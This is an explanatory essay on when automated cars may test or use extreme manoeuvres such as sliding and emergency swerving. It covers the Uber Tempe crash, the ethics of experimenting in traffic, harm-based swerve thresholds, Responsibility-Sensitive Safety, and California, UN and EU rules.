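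At the time of the crash, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator on board. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application explaining how the company would manage crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review it. It also recommended that NHTSA, the federal regulator, require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments. It recommended that Uber complete a formal safety management system.

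### The case against experimenting in traffic

People on the pavement or in other cars have not agreed to take part in a test. A passenger can accept the risk of an experimental ride, but the passenger's consent doesn't give the company permission to risk the life of a cyclist in the next lane.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of new technology as an experiment on society. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) proposes conditions for an acceptable experiment, including that there is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, that the organisers contain the possible harm, that the people affected know about the experiment, and that a democratically legitimate body has approved it.

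Practising slides in traffic fails several of these conditions. Tyre behaviour depends on the road surface and load, whether or not anyone is nearby, so a car can learn about it on a closed course. Harm is also difficult to contain in traffic, because a sliding car may need several lanes.

A car that learns by trial and error can have its software corrected after a fatal crash, but the correction doesn't help the person it killed, even if it later saves ten others. The NTSB makes a more practical argument about road testing in general, which is that developers should expect an unfinished system to fail, and that they need several layers of protection because its failures happen among the public.

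One objection to the consent argument is that nobody asks pedestrians' permission before a learner driver sets off. Society permits learners through public rules, and could permit automated cars in the same way. The comparison is a good defence of supervised road testing, but it does little to justify deliberate experiments, because no responsible instructor tells a learner to find out how fast the car can take a bend in traffic.

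### The case for limited experiments

Delaying automated cars can also lead to deaths. In Senate testimony, the NTSB said that 36,560 people died on United States roads in 2018 and that automated cars and collision-avoidance technology could reduce crashes significantly. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND Corporation report *The Enemy of Good*, argue that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. If automated cars that caused 10 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers had done all the driving in 2018, about 3,700 fewer people would have died.

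This is a strong argument for releasing cars that are already safer. To justify experiments in traffic, a developer would also have to show that they bring the release forward, and that the benefit of an earlier release outweighs the harm the experiments cause. Practice at the limits of handling would prevent only some crashes. Better handling could not have helped the woman in Tempe while the software was suppressing the brakes.

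Another argument for experimenting on public roads is that untested behaviour will reach them anyway. If a car first slides on black ice with a passenger aboard, the passenger is part of an unplanned experiment. It would be safer for that first slide to happen at a chosen time, with an expert driver and little traffic. A closed course is better for testing how the tyres behave. The argument is stronger for testing how other people react, such as whether the driver behind brakes in time when an automated car swerves, because actors on a track know that they are in a test.

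Finally, some experiments are nearly harmless. A car can check for a minimum level of grip by braking at 0.25 g for a fifth of a second, which slows it by less than 2 km/h. Many human drivers unnecessarily brake harder than that, so the lack of consent seems much less important.

Even tiny risks add up across a fleet, though. If a pulse has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, 10,000 cars that each do it once a day will cause three or four crashes a year. The people most likely to be hurt are those in the vehicles behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, but the NTSB doesn't say that unexpected braking caused them.

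The arguments for experiments justify gentle probing in some circumstances, but not sliding in traffic. The developer should first show that the car can't learn what it needs elsewhere. The action should be one that a careful driver might take anyway, with no vehicle close behind, and the car should stay in its safe set even if the grip is the lowest plausible for the conditions. Regulators should also know about the experiments, since the developer can't ask every road user for consent.

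### Silent testing, replay and pooled data

Developers can get much of the same knowledge without letting new software control the car. In silent testing, which Tesla has called "shadow mode", the new software runs on the car's computer and receives live sensor data. It calculates steering and braking commands, but the existing software or a human does the driving. Engineers then look for moments when the new software's commands differ from how the car was driven. Silent testing in Tempe could have revealed when the software would have braked for objects that weren't there, without making the car stop unnecessarily.

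Replay starts from a recorded event. If a safety driver takes over to avoid a cyclist, engineers can simulate the next few seconds to see whether the software alone would have avoided the cyclist. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran its September 2018 software on a reconstruction of the scene. It classified the woman correctly from about 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

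Pooling data across a fleet makes up for how rarely any one car meets an emergency at the limit. At the rate assumed in the previous section, one such emergency in 200,000 km, a car driving 200 km a day would meet one about every three years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet one a day on average. If one car slides on ice, its data can improve the tyre model in all of them.

But a log doesn't show what an untried action would have done. Video from the Tempe car shows the woman looking towards it about a second before the impact. If the car had braked hard or swerved, she might have stopped, jumped back or walked on. Volvo's 20 variations all assumed that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed, which is reasonable but can't be confirmed from the recording.

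Statisticians can sometimes estimate the results of new software from old logs. Let b(a|x) be the probability that the old software chose action a in situation x, and π(a|x) the probability that the new software would choose it. If r is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for a crash, an estimate of the new software's success rate from n recorded emergencies is

(1/n) Σ r × π(a|x)/b(a|x).

The fraction gives more weight to actions that the old software rarely took but the new software favours. Suppose the old software swerved in 1 per cent of emergencies and braked in the rest, while the new software would always swerve. Each recorded swerve then has a weight of 100, and each recorded braking has a weight of zero. Of 1,000 recorded emergencies, only about ten contribute to the estimate, so it is very uncertain.

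If the old software never swerved, its logs contain no swerves, and pooling logs from many cars won't help. A fleet could collect the missing data by swerving at random in a few emergencies, but that would be a deliberate experiment on the people nearby. Alternatively, a simulator can combine closed-course tests, which can measure how the car swerves, with recordings of human drivers, which can show how people react when someone swerves in front of them. The simulator's results are only as accurate as its models of the tyres and the people.

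Silent testing has the same problem. If the silent software had been in control and braked half a second earlier than the active software, the car would have been in a different place from then on, and the driver behind might have responded differently. The sensors record only what followed from the active software's choice. Silent testing is therefore good for finding perception errors and unnecessary interventions, but much weaker as a test of a long evasive manoeuvre.

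### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the regulations for road tests. Several of them limit how a company can experiment:

- Before road testing, the manufacturer must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operating environment as closely as practicable, and must reasonably conclude that it is safe.
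- It must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews this.
- Safety drivers need defensive training, including practical experience of recovering from hazardous situations.
- They must obey traffic law whether or not the car is driving itself, except when breaking it is necessary for someone's safety.
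- The manufacturer must be able to pay up to $5 million in damages.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the order of testing. A company starts with a safety driver, moves on to driverless tests, and only then applies for commercial use. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) in each testing phase. If emergencies at the limit of handling occur on average once per 200,000 km, a company has about a two-in-three chance of completing a phase without meeting one. The mileage requirement therefore tests ordinary driving but provides little evidence of how a car handles emergencies.

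The requirement closest to the limits of handling is a monthly report of hard braking. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), a manufacturer must report any event in which the automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s. The manufacturer must also give the type of object that triggered the braking, or state that the system recognised none. The requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect.

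A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about 0.51 g, so the report misses many events at the limit, especially on slippery roads:

| Event on a road that the rule covers | Reportable as hard braking? |
|---|---|
| One second of full braking on dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) | Yes |
| Full braking on hard-packed snow (μ = 0.2) | No, the car can't decelerate at more than about 2 m/s² |
| A swerve at 0.9 g without braking | No |
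| A pulse of 0.5 g for a fifth of a second to test the grip | No |

A car could therefore slide repeatedly on snow without triggering a braking report. Counting events in which the tyres reached a given share of the available grip would capture these slides, but the car would need a reliable estimate of the friction coefficient, μ. It would be simpler to also report large sideslip angles and interventions by electronic stability control (ESC).

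The requirements for permits, safety drivers and braking reports don't mention deliberate experiments either. They define testing as driving to assess, demonstrate and validate what the system can do, which could include some experiments. But a company planning to make its cars slide in traffic would struggle to argue that this poses no unreasonable risk. The exception to traffic law covers actions necessary for safety, so it wouldn't cover sliding to collect data.

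The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. Robotaxi companies must also follow separate rules from the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new regulations leave unchanged (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

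### Federal, British and European rules

In the United States, federal standards cover how manufacturers build vehicles, while states regulate driving on their roads. NHTSA's main source of information about automated cars in traffic is a standing order from 2021 that requires companies to report certain crashes. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. A car that slides across two lanes without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report, because the order is about crashes.

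Britain allows trials of self-driving cars under existing traffic law. The government's code of practice calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate system for authorising finished vehicles. Under its safety principles, these vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Neither the code nor the Act sets out a specific procedure for practising slides on public roads, and someone who arranged a slide in traffic could face prosecution for dangerous driving.

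Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has set common technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Member states still largely decide for themselves whether to allow prototype tests on public roads, so a developer may need separate permission in each country. In Germany, for example, the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues test permits. The general duty not to endanger others limits deliberate sliding more than any rule written specifically for driving at the limits of handling.

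## When should a car in service use an extreme manoeuvre?

A car in service carries passengers and has strangers around it, so it should use an extreme manoeuvre only when every gentler option is likely to end worse. Engineers have to write this rule in advance because the software has only a fraction of a second to decide.

Arab and colleagues propose a trigger for evasive manoeuvres. The car acts when the estimated probability of a loss exceeds a set threshold and the loss would be irreversible. This identifies an emergency, but it ignores the danger of the manoeuvre itself. A fuller rule needs at least four conditions:

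- Braking alone will not avoid the crash.
- The car has verified that the escape path is free, and expects it to stay free.
- The car knows the friction coefficient, μ, well enough to tell whether its tyres can deliver the manoeuvre.
- The car can recover afterwards, so that it ends up driving normally or stopped somewhere safe.

The friction condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h detects an obstacle 11.8 m ahead and has to move 2 m sideways to miss it. The table applies the earlier formulas for stopping and swerving to this case, with the simplification that the brakes and steering respond instantly.

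| Actual μ | Impact speed after full braking | Sideways movement on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 km/h | 2.2 m |
| 0.7 | 39 km/h | 1.7 m |
| 0.5 | 46 km/h | 1.2 m |
| 0.3 | 52 km/h | 0.7 m |

Braking gets worse gradually as grip falls, but the swerve has a threshold. It works at μ = 0.9, but below about 0.81 the car hits the obstacle at nearly 60 km/h, though perhaps with only a corner. Before swerving, the car therefore has to confirm that μ is at least 0.81, which the gentle 0.25 g brake pulse described earlier couldn't do. A steering delay of 0.2 s also uses up 3.3 m, which is enough to make the swerve fail even on the dry road.

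### A certain crash against a possible worse one

Suppose μ is 0.9. Braking leads to a certain impact at 30 km/h. Swerving avoids the crash, but with probability p it fails and the car hits something at 60 km/h. If harm grows with the nth power of speed, swerving has the lower expected harm when

p × 60ⁿ < 30ⁿ, or p < 1/2ⁿ.

If harm grows with the square of speed, as kinetic energy does, swerving is better than braking when its chance of failure is below 25 per cent. If harm grows with the fourth power of speed, the limit is 6.25 per cent. A car that estimates a 15 per cent chance of failure should therefore swerve under the first assumption and brake under the second.

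Published injury curves help to choose between them. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian Fatality Risk as a Function of Car Impact Speed*, fitted German crash data with the formula

risk of death = 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v)),

where v is the impact speed in km/h. For people inside a car, Joksch (1993) proposed a rule of thumb in *Velocity Change and Fatality Risk in a Crash*. A driver's risk of death is roughly (Δv/114)⁴, where Δv is the sudden change in the car's speed in km/h. When a car hits something heavy and solid, Δv is close to the impact speed. Tefft (2011) estimated the risk of severe injury as well as death in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, and the table interpolates between his values.

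| Measure of harm | At 30 km/h | At 60 km/h | Swerve if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's severe injury (Tefft) | about 15% | about 70% | 21% |
| Pedestrian's death (Rosén and Sander) | 1.5% | 18% | 8% |
| Driver's death (Joksch) | 0.5% | 7.6% | 6.25% |

The fourth power clearly fits deaths better than the square does, but severe injuries are closer to the square, partly because their risk is already high at 60 km/h and cannot exceed 100 per cent. Joksch's rule comes from much older cars, so its absolute risks are doubtful today, but the decision depends only on the ratio between the two speeds. A developer who gives most weight to preventing deaths should therefore require a chance of failure well below 10 per cent.

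The choice then depends on p, which is hard to estimate. If a car puts its chance of failure at 5 per cent when the true figure is 15 per cent, it will swerve, and the expected number of deaths, based on the pedestrian curve, will be nearly twice what it would have been with braking.

Using the method from the section on release, a developer needs 11 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 25 per cent, and 47 to show that it is below 6.25 per cent. The trials also have to resemble the emergency in question. Success in Arab and colleagues' simulations depended heavily on the time to collision, so an average across short and long warnings would be a poor guide to either.

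### How often would a car need it?

One view is that a cautious automated car will seldom need to swerve at the limit. It can slow down near parked vans and keep its distance. If something still goes wrong, it can brake in its lane, as the driver behind expects. Waymo reports that slowing down early was often sufficient in the reconstructed fatal crashes described earlier. Even Toyota Research Institute, which works on automated drifting, acknowledges that most crashes occur in mundane situations.

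Crash rates from driverless service are consistent with this. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, reported 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than for human drivers, and 96 per cent fewer between vehicles at junctions. Many of the researchers worked for Waymo. The figures count crashes, so they don't show how often the cars faced emergencies or how hard they had to brake or steer to escape them. The cars also drove mostly in warm cities, where ice is rare.

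The opposing view starts with conflicts that other road users cause. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't rule out being hit, however carefully it drives, and a rule against ever taking that risk would keep it parked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to explain why absolute safety is impossible. A careful car can also lose grip on unexpected ice.

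The case for extreme manoeuvres is stronger when the car is already sliding than when another driver pulls out in front of it. When another driver pulls out, the car can usually choose between braking and swerving, and the expected-harm calculation often favours braking. A car already sliding on ice no longer has a calm option, and skilful countersteering is better than steering in a way that worsens the slide. The record of electronic stability control (ESC) shows that loss of control was common in fatal crashes with human drivers. This is a good reason to give automated cars recovery skills, even if a well-driven one rarely needs them, but a much weaker reason for them to slide deliberately.

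### Moving the risk to someone else

Braking in lane mostly leaves the risk with the people already in the conflict, while a swerve can move it to someone uninvolved, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

The software cannot use one fixed limit on the chance that a swerve fails, because the right limit depends on who is in front of the car and who is beside it. Suppose braking would end in a 30 km/h impact with the back of a heavy lorry, where the driver's risk of death is about 0.5 per cent by Joksch's rule, and a failed swerve would hit a cyclist at 60 km/h. If the cyclist's risk is similar to a pedestrian's, at 18 per cent, swerving is better only when the chance of failure is below about 2.6 per cent. If braking would instead hit a pedestrian, and a failed swerve would take the car into a wall, the limit rises to about 20 per cent.

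Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, offer a formal way to protect bystanders. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules of driving into formulas. The last rule is that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another one. The duty applies when another road user has failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation and a "legal" evasive manoeuvre exists. To be legal, the manoeuvre has to meet these requirements:

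- If the other road user carries on as before, the manoeuvre avoids the collision and restores a safe distance by the end.
- At its start, it respects the car's duties towards everyone else nearby.
- Its sideways acceleration, braking and forward acceleration stay within preset limits.

The duties towards others depend on safe distances. If a car swerves in front of a vehicle travelling in the next lane, the gap between them should be at least

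vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the car in front. The vehicle behind may accelerate at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. With both at 60 km/h, a response time of 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 44 m. If the vehicle behind can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 22 m is enough.

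Whether a swerve is legal can therefore depend on an assumption about how hard another driver will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, and allow them to differ on wet or icy roads. The limit on sideways acceleration matters just as much. With a limit of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 19 m to move over by 2 m, so the car in the earlier example would have to brake.

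RSS is a sensible restraint on swerving, but its proofs don't cover a car that has lost its grip, because they assume that the car achieves the acceleration it plans. They also assume limits on what others do, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model, notes that nobody can ensure future safety without such assumptions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original proposal doesn't state its rules in formal logic, which can hide ambiguities. The assumption that the other road user carries on as before is especially doubtful in an emergency, when a pedestrian may jump back into the path the car has just chosen.

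Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, took a stricter position in its 2017 guidelines. They prohibit software from choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features, and from offsetting victims against one another. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, but held that people who take part in creating a risk must not sacrifice those who do not. On that view, a car may not knowingly steer into someone on the pavement to save its passengers, even if doing so would reduce the expected harm.

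The principle is harder to apply to small probabilities. Almost any swerve puts some bystander at slight risk, so banning all such risk would rule out even a swerve nearly certain to save a child. A workable compromise is to exclude paths known to be occupied, and to require a much lower chance of failure where someone might be nearby.

The commission also said that a car should accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. A car should therefore not risk a rollover to avoid a hare. A deer is different, since hitting one at high speed can hurt the occupants.

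### Rollover, loose passengers and surprise

On level ground, a car tips over only if its sideways acceleration, in units of g, exceeds roughly half its track width divided by the height of its centre of gravity. For a saloon with a track of 1.55 m and a centre of gravity 0.55 m up, that is 1.4 g, so the tyres slide first. A loaded van with a track of 1.7 m and a centre of gravity 0.95 m up can tip at 0.9 g, which its tyres can reach on dry asphalt. Most rollovers happen when a vehicle moving sideways hits a kerb or digs its wheels into soft ground. A slide that would be harmless on a skidpad can therefore roll a car at the edge of a road, so the check that the escape path is free has to include kerbs and verges.

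Passengers may not be wearing belts, and in an automated shuttle they may be standing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets limits for vehicles meant to carry standing or unrestrained people. Where no specific traffic rules apply, the vehicle's combined horizontal acceleration may not exceed 2.4 m/s², or about 0.24 g, or change faster than 5 m/s³. An emergency can justify exceeding these limits. At 2.4 m/s², the swerve in the earlier example would need 21 m instead of 11 m. But full braking on a dry road would also throw standing passengers over, so their presence is mainly a reason to drive slowly enough that the vehicle needs neither a sharp swerve nor full braking.

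A sudden intervention can also startle people. When a driver-assistance system turns the wheel, the driver may resist it or overcorrect once it stops steering. Drivers in nearby cars may not have time to react. The simulated human driver described earlier took 1.4 seconds to respond to a braking car, while a 2 m swerve on dry asphalt lasts about 0.7 seconds. The car must therefore find a path that is safe even if nobody makes room.

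### What the rules allow

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, has allowed emergency steering since its 2018 amendments. UNECE (2018), the UN body behind the regulation, defines an emergency steering function as one that detects a potential collision and steers automatically for a limited time to avoid or soften it. The accompanying proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2017), required auditors to examine the manufacturer's methods for ensuring safety.

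Under the rules as adopted in 2018, the function may not steer the car across a lane marking, except to bring it back to its original lane. Where one side has no marking, the function may move the car at most 0.75 m that way. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on either side, so it can steer around a cyclist at the edge of the lane but not a lorry blocking the lane.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives on motorway-like roads and a person has to be ready to take over. Under the regulation, as quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*, a collision risk is "imminent" when the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, according to the regulation's text in Law Insider's *Emergency Manoeuvre*.

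To apply this definition on a slippery road, the system needs an accurate estimate of the grip. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in 28 m, but on hard-packed snow with μ = 0.2 it needs 71 m. If its software assumed dry asphalt, it would detect the emergency far too late to stop.

Countries disagreed over how far such a manoeuvre could go. In 2020 the carmakers' organisation OICA argued for permitting lane changes in emergencies, and the British expert supported it, according to records at GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The working group couldn't agree, and the original regulation allowed evasive steering only within the lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, but they don't permit a violent swerve into the next lane.

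The European Commission's 2022 text on fully automated vehicles goes further, naming both braking and evasive steering as appropriate emergency responses. The car may not weight lives by personal characteristics or put its occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside. Its strategy must take account of how vulnerable other road users are, and after an evasive manoeuvre it must aim to resume stable motion as soon as technically possible. These requirements cover the third-party and recovery conditions well, but they don't set an acceptable chance of failure.

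In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, but they are not yet in force. They require systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a later date for draft Regulation 185, the version that governs vehicle approvals. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object within six months.

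The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits rare manoeuvres, since no short list of track tests could cover them. It also leaves manufacturers largely responsible for justifying their own thresholds for swerving, so the result will depend on how closely authorities examine those justifications. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the regulations a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

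The drafters also have not decided whether animals should count as road users, which affects when a car should swerve. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed that they should. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the working group agreed to discuss the proposal further.

### Emergency steering in production cars

Production systems do much less than the research systems. Many carmakers sell evasive steering assistance that activates only after the driver acts. Ford's version, for example, adds steering support once the driver starts to steer around a slower or stationary vehicle. The driver decides whether to swerve and which way, so the system doesn't need to solve the decision problem described above.

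Other systems start a small correction themselves. European Union rules require new cars to have emergency lane keeping, with a two-year delay for those with hydraulic power steering. Euro NCAP's *Protocol crash avoidance lane departure collisions* describes such a system as one that corrects the car's heading automatically and is on by default. It can stop a distracted driver from drifting into oncoming traffic using a fraction of the available grip.

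None of these functions slides the car on purpose. Toyota Research Institute wants to go further, and its page about driving at the limits of handling describes cars that react correctly when they slide on ice and lend an expert's skills to an ordinary driver. Such a system would still share control with a person, who might be countersteering at the same moment or might have frozen in panic.
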